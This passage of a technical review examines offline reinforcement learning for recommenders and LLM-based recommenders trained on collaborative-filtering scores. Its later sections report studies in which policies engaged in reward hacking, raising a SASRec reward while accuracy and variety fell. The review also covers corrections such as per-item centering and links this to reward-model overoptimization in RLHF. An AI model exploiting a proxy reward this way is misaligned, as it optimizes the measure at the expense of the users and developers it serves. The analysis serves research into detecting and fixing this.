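MOPO's guarantee holds only if the total penalty is at least as large as the mismatch. D(s) is never negative, so adding it to an uncertainty penalty that already meets this condition cannot break it. The same is true of any nonnegative quantity, including an irrelevant one such as a video's length in minutes. Each addition also lowers the guaranteed return by twice its size. With λ₂ = 5 and a normalized divergence of 0.4, the guaranteed return falls by 4 per round, while the policies on KuaiRec earned less than 1 per round. If DORL adds the entropy as a bonus, the total penalty can be negative, and the condition then fails.

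The entropy penalty would improve the guarantee if the divergence were large wherever the uncertainty penalty understated the mismatch. Gao and colleagues give an intuitive reason to expect this, which is that a user's preferences may remain hidden in a state where the logging policy showed only a few items. They do not prove an inequality between the divergence and d₁ or d_V, and none holds in general. For example, a user model with perfect predictions has no mismatch, however skewed the log is. A model trained on a uniform log with only a handful of responses could also make large errors, even though the divergence is zero.

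The connection is weaker still for DeepFM, the user model in the DORL experiments, because its predictions don't depend on what the user has just watched. The accuracy of those predictions depends on how well the log covers the user and the item, while the entropy depends on what other people watched after the same last few videos. The bound therefore motivates the entropy penalty but doesn't imply it. Researchers could test the connection directly on KuaiRec by checking whether the user model's errors are larger for the videos that a policy recommends in low-entropy states.

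### Variety in the log and variety for the user

DORL pools the logs of all users, so high entropy does not mean that any individual user received varied recommendations. Suppose that, after a dance clip, the logging policy always showed cooking to half of the users and football to the other half. The pooled entropy would be the highest possible for two items, even though each user's entropy would be zero. The users shown cooking never had a chance to respond to football at that point, which is the problem the entropy penalty is meant to detect.

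The entropy calculation also counts individual videos and ignores their categories. If the logging policy followed a dance clip with any of 1,000 other dance clips equally often, the entropy would be high even though users saw only dancing. A policy that imitated this pattern would immediately trigger the exit rule. The longer interactions on KuaiRec suggest that high-entropy states there usually led to a mix of tags, or that the bonus for staying taught the policy to avoid the exit. Another platform's logs could differ.

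Variety in a log also does not show that users liked it. Part of the entropy in Kuaishou's logs may reflect which of its many recommendation policies handled a request. The experiments on repetition gave mixed evidence about how much variety people want. DORL's entropy term does not use users' responses, so a state in which users watched ten different videos to the end has the same entropy as one in which they skipped all ten.

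Shu and colleagues revised the entropy calculation for a different reason. They note that errors accumulate in the later states of a simulated interaction, so they calculate the entropy from k randomly chosen earlier positions instead of the last k. In round 20, a video from round 2 is as likely to be used as the one from round 19. The penalty then depends less on the most recent states, where errors have accumulated, but it is also less sensitive to the last few videos, which the exit rule checks.

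## Repairing the predicted reward: ROLeR, DARLR and diffusion models

An uncertainty penalty can only lower a predicted reward. Suppose the user model predicts a watch ratio of 0.4 for a cooking clip, but the true ratio would be 0.9. A pessimistic method leaves the prediction at 0.4 or lowers it, so the policy learns to skip a clip the user would enjoy. DORL's entropy penalty doesn't help, because it ignores how users responded. ROLeR, DARLR and a diffusion-based user model all keep an uncertainty penalty but also try to correct predictions that are too high or too low.

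### ROLeR: rewards from similar users

Zhang and colleagues designed ROLeR on the assumption that people with similar tastes respond similarly to the same item. For each user u, ROLeR finds the k most similar users, or neighbors, by comparing their interaction histories or the embeddings that the user model learned for them. It then replaces the predicted reward for item i with the neighbors' average:

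r̃(u, i) = (1/k) Σ r(u′, i)

where the sum runs over the neighbors u′. This step needs no further training. Suppose three neighbors have the following rewards for the cooking clip.

| Neighbor | Cosine similarity to the user | Reward for the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Eva | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Finn | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Grace | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The average is 0.9, so ROLeR raises the estimate from 0.4 to the correct value. It then applies a new uncertainty penalty, P(u), which is the average distance to the neighbors. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so P(u) is 0.2 here. The training reward is

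r = r̃ × (1 − P(u)) + λ_E P_E

where P_E is DORL's entropy term. Before that term, the clip's reward is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

P(u) depends on the user but not on the item, so all of this user's predicted rewards fall by 20 percent and, apart from the entropy term, the ranking of her items stays the same. The penalty mainly reduces how much users without close neighbors influence the policy. The ROLeR paper also describes the rule as an average of the neighbors' rewards, weighted in proportion to similarity. That version could change the ranking, because it favors items that the closest neighbors liked.

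Averaging can reduce model exploitation if the errors differ from user to user. In the earlier example with 1,000 rarely logged items, the item with the highest predicted reward had a prediction of 0.89 and a true reward of 0.40. If each prediction were an average over ten users with independent errors, the highest would fall to about 0.55, and the recommender would correctly choose a well-logged item worth 0.60. But a user model has one embedding for each item, so it may overrate an item for everyone. If the ten errors had a correlation of 0.5, the highest prediction would still be about 0.76.

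Sparse logs also limit what neighbors can contribute. KuaiRand's training log covers 0.7 percent of user-video pairs, so even 200 neighbors would together have only about 1.4 recorded responses per video on average. Most of the values averaged across neighbors would have to be other predictions.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a policy trained on the neighbors' rewards loses at most

2(L·d_m + Q_m·ε) / (1 − γ)

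compared with the best policy. L limits how quickly values can change with distance, d_m is the largest distance to a neighbor, Q_m is the largest possible value, and ε shrinks as k grows. A larger k therefore reduces ε but may add more distant neighbors. The bound is very loose at the sizes they used. With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9, 50 neighbors and 95 percent confidence, the term with ε alone contributes at least 38, although the largest possible return is 10. The proof also treats the neighbors' feedback as correct on average, which exposure bias makes doubtful.

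### DARLR: choosing reference users during training

ROLeR calculates its averages once, before policy training. DARLR updates them throughout training and uses a second reinforcement-learning agent, the selector, to choose whose rewards to average. At each recommendation, the selector picks reference users one at a time until it has a set number. Zhang and colleagues tried 10 to 40 on KuaiRec and 50 to 200 on KuaiRand. The averaging rule is

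r̂(u, i) ← (1/|U|) Σ r̂(u′, i)

where U is the set of reference users. The new value replaces the old one, and later updates build on it. ROLeR's averages can serve as the starting values, which reduces the risk that early mistakes by the selector carry forward.

The log doesn't show which reference users are best, so the selector needs a reward of its own. For choosing user v as a reference for user u, it receives

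r_sel = r̂ + λ_s cos(p_u, p_v) + λ_d D(v)

Here r̂ is the estimated recommendation reward, and p_u and p_v are the rows for users u and v in the table of predicted rewards. D(v) is the average of 1 − cosine similarity between v and the reference users already chosen. The second term favors users similar to u, and the third favors users who differ from those already chosen. With r̂ = 0.9, a similarity of 0.7, D(v) = 0.3, λ_s = 1 and λ_d = 0.1, the selector receives a reward of 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.03 = 1.63.

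DARLR also replaces the uncertainty penalty with

P = |r̂ − r̂_prev| / (similarity + diversity)

where r̂_prev is the previous estimate and the denominator adds the unweighted similarity and D terms. A large change in the estimate leads to a large penalty unless the reference users are similar to u and varied. If DARLR raises the cooking clip from 0.4 to 0.9 using reference users with a similarity of 0.8 and a diversity of 0.2, then P = 0.5. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the training reward is 0.85 plus the entropy term.

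The penalty measures how much the estimate changed, which can differ from how wrong it is. If the next update leaves the estimate at 0.9, the penalty is zero, even if the user would skip the clip.

### A diffusion-based user model

Shu and colleagues used a diffusion model instead of DeepFM to predict rewards. Training adds noise to a logged reward in small steps, and a neural network learns to predict that noise from the noisy reward and the user's and item's embeddings. To predict a new reward, the model starts with random noise and removes it step by step.

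Predictions vary with the starting noise, so the method draws several, uses their mean as the predicted reward and subtracts their variance as an uncertainty penalty. For example, predictions of 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.2 have a mean of 0.70 and a variance of 0.16. This allows uncertainty to be estimated without an ensemble of models. However, the variance, like DORL's predicted noise, can reflect real differences among viewers as well as a lack of data.

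### Results on KuaiRec and KuaiRand

The table compares DORL, ROLeR and DARLR with a policy trained on the true reward function of the test environment. All four use the actor-critic algorithm A2C.

| Dataset | Method | Cumulative reward | Reward per round | Length | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec | DORL | 20.5 ± 2.7 | 0.767 | 26.7 | 0.379 |
| KuaiRec | ROLeR | 33.2 ± 2.6 | 1.229 | 27.0 | 0.444 |
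| KuaiRec | DARLR | 35.2 ± 2.8 | 1.260 | 27.4 | 0.487 |
| KuaiRec | True reward | 36.7 ± 3.5 | 1.560 | 23.6 | 0.559 |
| KuaiRand | DORL | 11.9 ± 1.0 | 0.428 | 27.6 | 0.296 |
| KuaiRand | ROLeR | 13.5 ± 1.5 | 0.457 | 29.3 | 0.405 |
| KuaiRand | DARLR | 13.8 ± 1.9 | 0.467 | 29.2 | 0.418 |
| KuaiRand | True reward | 14.4 ± 2.0 | 0.499 | 28.6 | 0.411 |

On KuaiRec, ROLeR earned 60 percent more reward per round than DORL, and its interactions lasted about as long. One would expect this kind of gain from better predictions. On both datasets, DARLR's further gain is smaller than the reported variation.

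On KuaiRec, DARLR earned only 81 percent of the true-reward policy's reward per round, but its interactions lasted longer, so its total reached 96 percent of that policy's. A policy could also exceed the true-reward policy's total, since earning the same 1.56 per round for all 30 rounds would yield 46.8.

In the KuaiRec comparison, ROLeR also differs from DORL in two other ways. It uses an attention-based state tracker, and it starts policy training with random item embeddings instead of the user model's. Zhang and colleagues also ran DORL with these changes.

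| State tracker | Initial item embeddings | DORL | ROLeR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Random | 22.1 | 25.7 | 3.7 |
| Attention | From the user model | 22.5 | 27.6 | 5.1 |
| Attention | Random | 24.4 | 33.2 | 8.8 |

With both changes, DORL's cumulative reward rose from 20.5 to 24.4, which closes almost a third of the gap between the published results for DORL and ROLeR. ROLeR's new rewards and penalty account for the rest, but how much they help depends heavily on the tracker and the embeddings. ROLeR's 33.2 also comes from a version that subtracts the neighbor distance from the reward, while multiplying by 1 minus the distance worked best on the other three datasets.

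### DARLR's ablations

Zhang and colleagues changed one part of DARLR at a time.

| Version | KuaiRec | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|
| Full DARLR | 35.2 | 68.5 |
| With ROLeR's fixed reward | 32.5 | 66.0 |
| With ROLeR's penalty | 32.9 | 66.8 |
| Selector reward: r̂ and similarity | 34.2 | 67.7 |
| Selector reward: r̂ and diversity | 15.8 | 58.5 |
| Selector reward: r̂ only | 13.5 | 56.2 |
| ROLeR | 33.2 | 68.4 |

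DARLR did slightly worse than ROLeR when it updated only the reward or only the penalty. Similarity was by far the most important term in the selector's reward. Without it, the selector chose reference users so badly that the cumulative reward on KuaiRec fell by more than half. The diversity term added only about one point when similarity was present. No ablation rewarded the selector for similarity alone, so the ablations do not show whether r̂ helps.

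### Results on Coat and Yahoo

Shu and colleagues did not test the diffusion-based method on KuaiRec. The table gives cumulative rewards on the other datasets.

| Method | Coat | Yahoo | KuaiRand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORL | 71.4 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| ROLeR | 76.2 | 68.4 | 13.5 |
| DARLR | 78.0 | 68.5 | 13.8 |
| Diffusion-based method | 78.2 | 69.2 | 14.1 |
| True reward | 80.1 | 68.9 | 14.4 |

On Coat, DARLR closed about three-quarters of the gap between DORL and the true-reward policy. On Yahoo, that gap is only 2.5 points, less than the variation in the true-reward policy's result (3.3), and the diffusion-based method scored slightly above that policy.

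For these three datasets, the ROLeR study took its "true" rewards from a DeepFM model fitted to the test data. A method that smooths its predictions over similar users may match such rewards more easily than real responses. KuaiRec's recorded watch ratios are therefore a stronger test.

When Shu and colleagues put DeepFM back in place of the diffusion model, the cumulative reward fell to 72.4 on Coat and 12.1 on KuaiRand. Keeping the diffusion model but removing the diversity terms lowered it to 74.2 and 11.3. The better predictions therefore mattered more than the diversity terms on Coat, where users never left early, but less on KuaiRand.

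### What the true-reward policy implies for MCD

The true-reward policy has no prediction errors to exploit, yet it is more concentrated than DORL, with an MCD of 0.559 against 0.379 on KuaiRec and 0.411 against 0.296 on KuaiRand. An even mix of categories on KuaiRec would score about 0.39, so its users evidently watched more of the videos in some dominating categories. A policy that avoided those categories would give up reward, so low concentration is not a goal in itself.

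Zhang and colleagues conclude in the ROLeR paper that MCD should stay below 0.5 because higher values lead to short interactions. The results on KuaiRec do not support this threshold. The true-reward policy had an MCD above 0.5 and earned the most, while CQL had an MCD of 0.386 but its interactions lasted only 3.2 rounds.

Two policies can also have similar MCDs for different reasons. MOPO and DARLR had nearly equal MCDs on KuaiRec (0.479 and 0.487), but MOPO earned 0.892 per round and DARLR earned 1.260. MOPO concentrated its recommendations at least partly because it penalizes uncertainty, whereas DARLR's concentration may reflect what users like. Distinguishing these causes requires the reward as well as the MCD. Even the true-reward policy shows only which categories maximize watch ratios in this test. A platform might want to give less popular categories more exposure for other reasons,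 such as supporting new video makers.

### Majority taste

Averaging over similar users can again pull estimates toward majority taste if a user with unusual preferences has too few neighbors who share them. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 users would rate a clip 5 and the rest would rate it 2, so each fan has 19 fellow fans. With k = 10, a fan's predicted rating can be 5. With k = 50, at least 31 of her neighbors are not fans, and the prediction is at most 3.14. In the DARLR experiments, sparse datasets such as KuaiRand needed more reference users than dense ones, so this pull may be strongest where the log has the least information about unusual tastes.

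Cosine similarity can make the problem worse. Suppose one user's predicted rewards for three clips are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and another's are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. They disagree about the second and third clips, but their cosine similarity is 0.92 because all the rewards are positive. Subtracting each user's average first lowers the similarity to about −0.09. Without that step, a method may treat people with quite different tastes as close neighbors.

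The published averages don't clearly show that ROLeR and DARLR favor majority tastes too much. Both have a higher MCD than DORL, but their MCD is below the true-reward policy's on KuaiRec and within the reported variation of it on KuaiRand. ROLeR's predictions were more accurate than DORL's at every level of reward, whereas a strong pull toward the average would probably have made them less accurate at the extremes. These results could still hide losses for a minority of users, which researchers could check by reporting KuaiRec results separately for people with unusual preferences.

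### Exploiting a reward that changes

DARLR's updates give some protection against exploitation. When a policy recommends an overrated item, DARLR re-estimates the item's reward and may lower the estimate. However, the averaging rule applies only to items that the policy recommends, so the estimate for an underrated item that the policy avoids stays too low unless ROLeR's starting values have already corrected it.

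The selector can also introduce errors. Its reward includes r̂, so if r̂ reflects the latest average, the selector gets a higher reward for choosing reference users with high predictions for the item. This would favor overestimates, just as choosing the item with the highest prediction does. The poor results without the similarity term are consistent with this, although Zhang and colleagues attribute them more generally to the difficulty of judging reference users offline.

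Repeated averaging may also erase real differences between users. Suppose three users have estimates of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 for a clip, and each update replaces a user's estimate with the average of the other two. After one update the estimates are 0.9, 0.75 and 0.45, and after two they are 0.6, 0.675 and 0.825. With further updates, all three approach 0.7, and DARLR's penalty approaches zero because the estimates change less and less.

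DARLR's reward error was lower than ROLeR's and DORL's throughout training on both KuaiRec and Coat, which suggests that the updates improved the estimates overall. The policy may still exploit the remaining errors by favoring items that are overrated. The updates also reuse the same log, so they cannot correct an error that the logged responses support.

### Later work

In *Aggressive Exploration in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Better Recommendations*, Shi, Wang and Jing add the user model's uncertainty to the reward instead of subtracting it. They found that a DeepFM user model predicted higher variance for items users liked than for items they did not, so a penalty would lower the rewards of many good items. Their method, BRAVE, earned 28.3 on KuaiRec, compared with 12.0 for MBPO, which ignores uncertainty, and 11.4 for MOPO, which penalizes it. BRAVE earned 13.3 on KuaiRand and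 69.4 on Yahoo.

BRAVE's uncertainty is predicted noise, which can be high even for a video with plenty of logged data, so its success doesn't mean that optimism about a lack of data is generally safe. A video that some people replay has a higher average watch ratio and a wider spread than one that most people skip, whose ratios are close to zero. The bonus may therefore help mainly by correcting rewards that the model underestimates. BRAVE also needed tuning, and the best weight was 0.2 on KuaiRec and 0.02 on KuaiRand.

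Other work changes different parts of the simulation. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) uses a model to infer when users disengage, and reports substantially higher cumulative return than A2C in an online reinforcement-learning experiment based on KuaiRand. *Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling for Long-Term User Behavior Prediction in Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* (2025) tests a diffusion-based recommender on datasets including Coat and KuaiRec, but notes that customized settings make fair comparisons in this field difficult.

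*Beyond Static LLM Policies* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses information from outside the log. A large language model recommends items in simulated interactions, and a second network learns to distinguish the language model's choices from the policy's. The policy receives a higher reward when its choices resemble the language model's. The table shows cumulative rewards on Steam, a games platform, and on Amazon book ratings.

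| Method | Steam | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 42.2 | 35.4 |
| DORL | 38.3 | 33.9 |
| ROLeR | 43.0 | 39.5 |
| Learning from a language model | 78.5 | 48.2 |

ROLeR improved on A2C by 11 percent on Amazon but by only 2 percent on Steam, where the training log covers 0.145 percent of user-game pairs. This fits the expectation that neighbors help less when they have few recorded responses. The language model's knowledge of games and books does not depend on the number of responses in the log. However, the method that uses the language model gives more weight to demonstrations that the DeepFM user model scores highly, so DeepFM's errors can still affect what the policy learns.

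## Collaborative-filtering scores as rewards for language-model recommenders

A language model can also be the policy. It reads a list of a user's recent choices and generates the name or code of an item to recommend next. Researchers first fine-tune it to reproduce the choices in the log, then improve it with reinforcement learning. The reward can come from a collaborative-filtering model, which predicts a user's next choice from patterns across many users' histories. This model has the same role as DeepFM in the methods above, so the policy can exploit the model's errors too.

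### Generating and scoring an item

*MiniOneRec* (Kong, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), an open-source framework for such recommenders, gives each item a code called a Semantic ID. A text encoder turns the item's title and description into a list of numbers. The program finds the closest of 256 reference lists and subtracts it, then repeats the process on the remainder with a second and a third set of 256. The positions of the three matches form the code, for example (17, 203, 88), and products with similar descriptions tend to share its first part. While the language model generates a code, the program blocks any symbol that could not lead to an item in the catalogue. The simpler alternative is an Atomic ID, a single dedicated symbol for each item.

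The usual training algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has no critic. For each user history, the policy generates a group of items, typically 16, and the advantage of each item is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Each recommendation is judged alone, so there is no exit rule and no later reward.

The simplest reward is 1 if the item matches the user's next choice in the log and 0 otherwise. If one item in a group of 16 matches, its advantage is about 3.9 and each of the others has about −0.26. Usually no item matches, so the group gives no training signal. A collaborative-filtering score is more informative because it gives every item a different value. The studies below mostly use SASRec, an attention-based network trained to predict the next item in a history. The reward is SASRec's logit for the item, the raw score before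 conversion to a probability.

### Rising reward and falling accuracy

*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several rewards for a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, using Amazon reviews of industrial supplies and toys. The table gives NDCG@10, which measures how high the user's actual next item appears in the top ten. The last row is SASRec's accuracy when it ranks the items itself.

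| Reward | Industrial | Toys |
|---|---|---|
| Match, with a penalty for highly ranked wrong items | 0.1256 | 0.0762 |
| Match only | 0.1220 | 0.0733 |
| Similarity of text to the actual next item | 0.0394 | 0.0307 |
| SASRec score | 0.0414 | 0.0197 |
| *No language model: SASRec alone* | 0.0806 | 0.0374 |

The match reward has a built-in advantage because it trains the policy for almost exactly what NDCG measures. The comparison with SASRec is more informative, since a policy trained to maximize SASRec's scores was only about half as accurate as SASRec itself. Tan and colleagues also plotted reward and accuracy during training and found that the SASRec reward kept rising while accuracy declined. They call this reward hacking, the usual term in language-model research for what this report calls model exploitation. The plot is direct evidence of exploitation, which the KuaiRec comparisons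 lack, although "accuracy" here means predicting a logged choice, not satisfying a user.

Kong and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced their penalty for wrong items with SASRec's score. Accuracy fell significantly while the reward rose, and they also suspected reward hacking. Neither team investigated which part of the score was responsible.

### Splitting the score

In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Zhuangsheng Li and colleagues divide each score into two parts:

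r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

The item mean m(i) is item i's average score over many users' histories. The remainder ε(u, i) is the item's score for user u minus that average. If SASRec gives a shampoo an average score of 6 and a score of 7 for one user, the remainder for that user is 1.

The experiments used a 0.5-billion-parameter language model trained on Amazon reviews of beauty products (7,819 items) and sports goods (10,052 items). For each dataset and type of code, all versions started from the same fine-tuned model and then had 400 steps of GRPO with different rewards. Concentration was measured by counting how many different items the policy ranked first for at least one test user, with 15,750 test users for Beauty and 19,679 for Sports. The hit rate is the share of users whose actual next item was in the top ten. These are the results with Semantic IDs, averaged over three runs.

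| Reward | Beauty: first-ranked items | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: first-ranked items | Sports: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,317 | 8.51% | 840 | 4.73% |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 8.49% | 840 | 4.76% |
| Match, with ranking penalty | 1,659 | 8.76% | 788 | 4.95% |
| Full SASRec score | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| Item mean only | 32 | 3.18% | 15 | 3.06% |
| Remainder only | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |

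Training on the full score reduced the number of different items ranked first by 36 percent on Beauty and 80 percent on Sports. The hit rate hardly changed on Beauty, so anyone who monitored only accuracy would have missed this loss of variety. On Sports, accuracy also fell.

The random reward shows that GRPO does not narrow recommendations by itself. The match reward caused no comparable collapse either, even though its learning rate was about three times as high. The narrowing also does not come from a scorer that prefers the same items for everyone, since SASRec put 3,407 different items first across users when it ranked the Beauty catalogue directly.

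GRPO's advantage calculation suggests why the policy loses this variety. Subtracting the group average removes anything that raises all of one user's scores equally, but not anything that raises one item's score for all users. An item with a high mean score therefore tends to have a positive advantage in every group in which it appears, and each update makes the policy more likely to recommend it. Learning which users prefer which items takes more examples. The policy also receives scores only for items it generates, so SASRec's favorite for a particular user may never enter the group.

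The policy did move toward items with high means. On Beauty, the first-ranked item's mean was, on average, at the 84th percentile of the catalogue before training and at the 90th afterwards. This concentration can occur without an uncertainty penalty, unlike the concentration that pessimism causes.

### Whether the item mean is an error

Some products do sell to more people, so a high item mean can be correct, and the narrowing alone does not establish model exploitation. The Beauty result would count as exploitation if the hit rate is taken as the measure of real reward. But when Li and colleagues repeated the Beauty experiment with two larger language models, the full score raised the hit rate slightly, from 7.44 to 7.77 percent with one and from 8.11 to 8.21 percent with the other. The number of different items ranked first still fell, by 23 and 41 percent.

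In the main experiments, SASRec was also less accurate than the fine-tuned policy it was scoring, with hit rates of 6.95 percent on Beauty and 3.81 percent on Sports. There was therefore little reason to expect its scores to make the policy more accurate.

The overall hit rate does not show how hits shifted between groups of users. Li and colleagues found that, for users whose actual next item was between the 20th and 80th percentiles of popularity, training on the full score lowered the hit rate from 3.46 to 3.15 percent on Beauty and from 1.23 to 0.54 percent on Sports.

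### Centering

The first correction, per-item centering, subtracts each item's mean from its score and trains on the remainder alone. Suppose SASRec gives two users these scores for three products.

| | Shampoo | Sunscreen | Hair dye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hana's score | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Ivan's score | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Item mean | 6 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Hana's centered reward | 0 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Ivan's centered reward | 0 | −2 | 1.5 |

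With the original scores, the shampoo has the highest reward for both users. If each group contains all three products, the shampoo's advantage is 0.93 for Hana and 1.14 for Ivan, so training makes the model more likely to recommend it to both. After centering, the sunscreen has the highest advantage for Hana (1.28) and the hair dye has the highest for Ivan (1.16).

Centering also discards information. If both users would have bought the shampoo next, centering replaces correct scores with wrong ones. This may be why it lowered the hit rate on Beauty from 8.43 to 8.13 percent, a small but statistically significant loss.

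Li and colleagues estimated each mean from 4,000 histories before training and left SASRec unchanged. Using only 500 histories gave almost the same result.

### Standardization

After centering, some items' scores still vary more across users than others'. Suppose one item's scores have a standard deviation of 4 and another's have a standard deviation of 1, and a user's scores are 3 above average for the first and 2 above average for the second. Centering alone ranks the first item higher, although a score 3 above that item's average is unremarkable. Per-item standardization divides each centered score by the item's standard deviation, which gives 0.75 and 2, so the second item ranks higher.

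The reason for doing this resembles the earlier example with 1,000 rarely logged items. An item whose scores vary widely will be far above its average for many users, and will win often even if its mean is zero. The formula is

r_std(u, i) = (r(u, i) − m(i)) / max(σ(i), s₀)

where σ(i) is the item's standard deviation and s₀ is a minimum that prevents division by a very small number. Li and colleagues set s₀ so that a tenth of the catalogue fell below it, but removing it changed little.

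### KL and popularity penalties

Li and colleagues, again using Semantic IDs, compared their corrections with other ways to limit the damage. A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point. A popularity penalty subtracts up to 3 points from an item's score, depending on its popularity rank in the training data.

| Change to training on the SASRec score | Beauty: first-ranked items | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: first-ranked items | Sports: hit rate |
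|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| KL coefficient ten times as large | 847 | 8.43% | 192 | 4.26% |
| Standardizing each user's scores | 699 | 8.21% | 205 | 4.14% |
| Popularity penalty | 1,377 | 8.52% | 349 | 4.47% |
| Centering | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |
| Per-item standardization | 1,915 | 8.18% | 1,652 | 4.64% |

Raising the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 barely helped, but the larger value was still small. In one run with Atomic IDs, the policy's divergence from its starting point was 0.47, which the larger coefficient would turn into a penalty of about 0.005, whereas the advantages within a group have a standard deviation of 1. A much stronger penalty might have prevented the narrowing, though it would also have held back useful changes.

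Standardizing each user's scores across items did not help consistently either, which is expected because GRPO already makes a similar adjustment within each group.

The popularity penalty broadened recommendations less than centering did. Popularity, measured by the number of logged interactions on a logarithmic scale, explains only 38 percent of the variation in item means on Beauty and 67 percent on Sports. The penalty still had a higher hit rate than centering on both datasets, and on Beauty it restored both variety and accuracy to their levels before reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues tried only two penalty strengths, and the stronger one gave more variety on both datasets, so a larger penalty might have closed more of the gap with centering.

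Centering need not be all or nothing. The next table shows what happened when the reward contained different amounts of the item mean.

| Share of the item mean in the reward | Beauty: first-ranked items | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: first-ranked items | Sports: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200% | 358 | 7.37% | 46 | 3.57% |
| 100% (full score) | 837 | 8.43% | 169 | 4.18% |
| 50% | 1,349 | 8.50% | 364 | 4.56% |
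| 0% (centering) | 1,830 | 8.13% | 699 | 4.33% |

The steady trend is good evidence that the item mean contributes to the narrowing. It also suggests that a platform concerned with accuracy should keep some of the mean. A few items account for much of the effect, since reducing the scores of just the 79 Beauty items with the highest means achieved 30 percent of centering's gain in variety.

Phasing the correction in during training worked less well than applying a constant partial correction of about the same average strength. Once the policy has stopped generating an item, a better reward for that item has no effect.

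### How far the corrections carry over

Both corrections increased the number of first-ranked items with all four types of collaborative-filtering model that Li and colleagues tested, on both datasets and with both kinds of code. They did not always undo the narrowing. With Atomic IDs on Sports, the number fell from 463 to 168 under the full score and recovered only to 266 with centering and 366 with standardization.

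It is also unclear whether centering would have prevented the severe loss of accuracy in the earlier studies. Tan and colleagues appear to have run their reward comparison on a language model that had not been fine-tuned for recommendation. Their learning rate was about 30 times the one Li and colleagues used for the SASRec score with Semantic IDs. They also let the KL penalty's reference point move with the policy, which weakens the penalty. The milder results on Beauty may show an earlier stage of the same process. With Atomic IDs, higher learning rates produced more concentration, but Li and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on industrial supplies or toys.

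The largest language model in the study had 1.5 billion parameters. The reward covers a single recommendation, so the results don't cover satiation or users who leave. The test counts a hit when the policy predicts the next product in a log, and no user saw any of the recommendations, so it cannot show that users would prefer the broader selection. Exposure bias affects this test too, and the test probably undervalues a policy that recommends unfamiliar products.

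The results by popularity hint at who might gain. Compared with training on the full score, standardization on Beauty raised the hit rate from 3.15 to 4.01 percent for users whose next item was of middling popularity, but lowered it from 15.56 to 14.16 percent for users whose next item was among the most popular fifth.

### Reports from platforms

Companies that use generative recommenders have reported the same concern, usually with less detailed evidence. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) lists reward hacking as a risk whenever the external reward model is biased, but all its experiments are offline.

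*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) comes closer to a test with real users. A policy trained with GRPO improved on some of the reward model's offline measures, but in a two-week A/B test its effects on the main engagement measures were small and not statistically significant. Model exploitation would produce this result, but so would a real effect too small to detect. A second version limited GRPO's updates to cases where the reward model seemed reliable. In a separate test, this version increased the number of product categories that users saw and clicked on.

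Kuaishou has compared a reward model with real user feedback. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward model behind the company's first generative recommender as vulnerable to reward hacking. For the second version, Kuaishou tried a reward based on how long users watched each video, relative to their own viewing of videos of similar length. An explicit "dislike" counted against a video. Both rewards improved on the first version in A/B tests. In the main app, real feedback raised time spent by 0.30 percent and the reward model raised it by 0.27 percent. Comments rose by 15.5 percent with the reward model and by 0.9 percent with real feedback.

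This comparison does not demonstrate exploitation. The reward model combined several goals, while the feedback reward mainly concerned viewing time, so each policy did best on what its reward emphasized.

Training on real feedback also did not guarantee variety. When the second version, trained only on user feedback, handled all requests from a test group in the main app, views of new videos with little history fell by 44.7 percent compared with the first version. The two versions differ in architecture as well as reward, so either difference could explain the drop. By contrast, *GenRec* (2026), which describes a generative recommender on the homepage of the Chinese retailer JD, reports a 10 percent increase in the exposure of rarely chosen products and a 16 percent increase in clicks on them.

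## Comparison with reward-model overoptimization in language models

Developers of general-purpose language models also train a policy on predicted rewards. Their reward model predicts which responses people will prefer, and training can push a language model past the point where a higher predicted reward means a better response, a problem called reward-model overoptimization. Researchers have measured this problem more directly than model exploitation in recommenders, largely because a second, larger reward model can replace human raters at little cost.

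### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review by Liu, Shi and Sun (April 2026), describes the usual procedure. Developers first fine-tune a language model on human-written responses. They then ask people to compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often PPO, adjusts the language model to produce responses with higher predicted rewards.

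The standard way to fit the reward model assumes that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ for prompt x with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Rewards of 2 and 1 give the higher-reward response a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and so do rewards of 102 and 101. The comparisons so determine only the differences between rewards, whereas a watch ratio has a natural zero.

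Training then maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the language model in training, π_ref is a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from the first stage, and τ sets how strongly the KL penalty holds π near it.

| Language model | Recommender |
|---|---|
| Prompt | State |
| Response | Item |
| Reward model | User model |
| Comparisons of responses | Log |
| Reference model | Logging policy |
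| People's actual preferences | Real users' responses |

Liu, Shi and Sun treat the prompt as a state and the response as an action. The other pairings are inferences from how the two procedures work, and the pairing of the reference model with the logging policy is the loosest. A logging policy produces the data, and methods such as BCQ stay close to it. In language-model training, people often judge responses from a different model, so staying near the reference model does not guarantee staying near the data. However, developers can calculate the reference model's probability for any response, while recommender researchers usually have to estimate the logging policy.

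### Gold and proxy rewards

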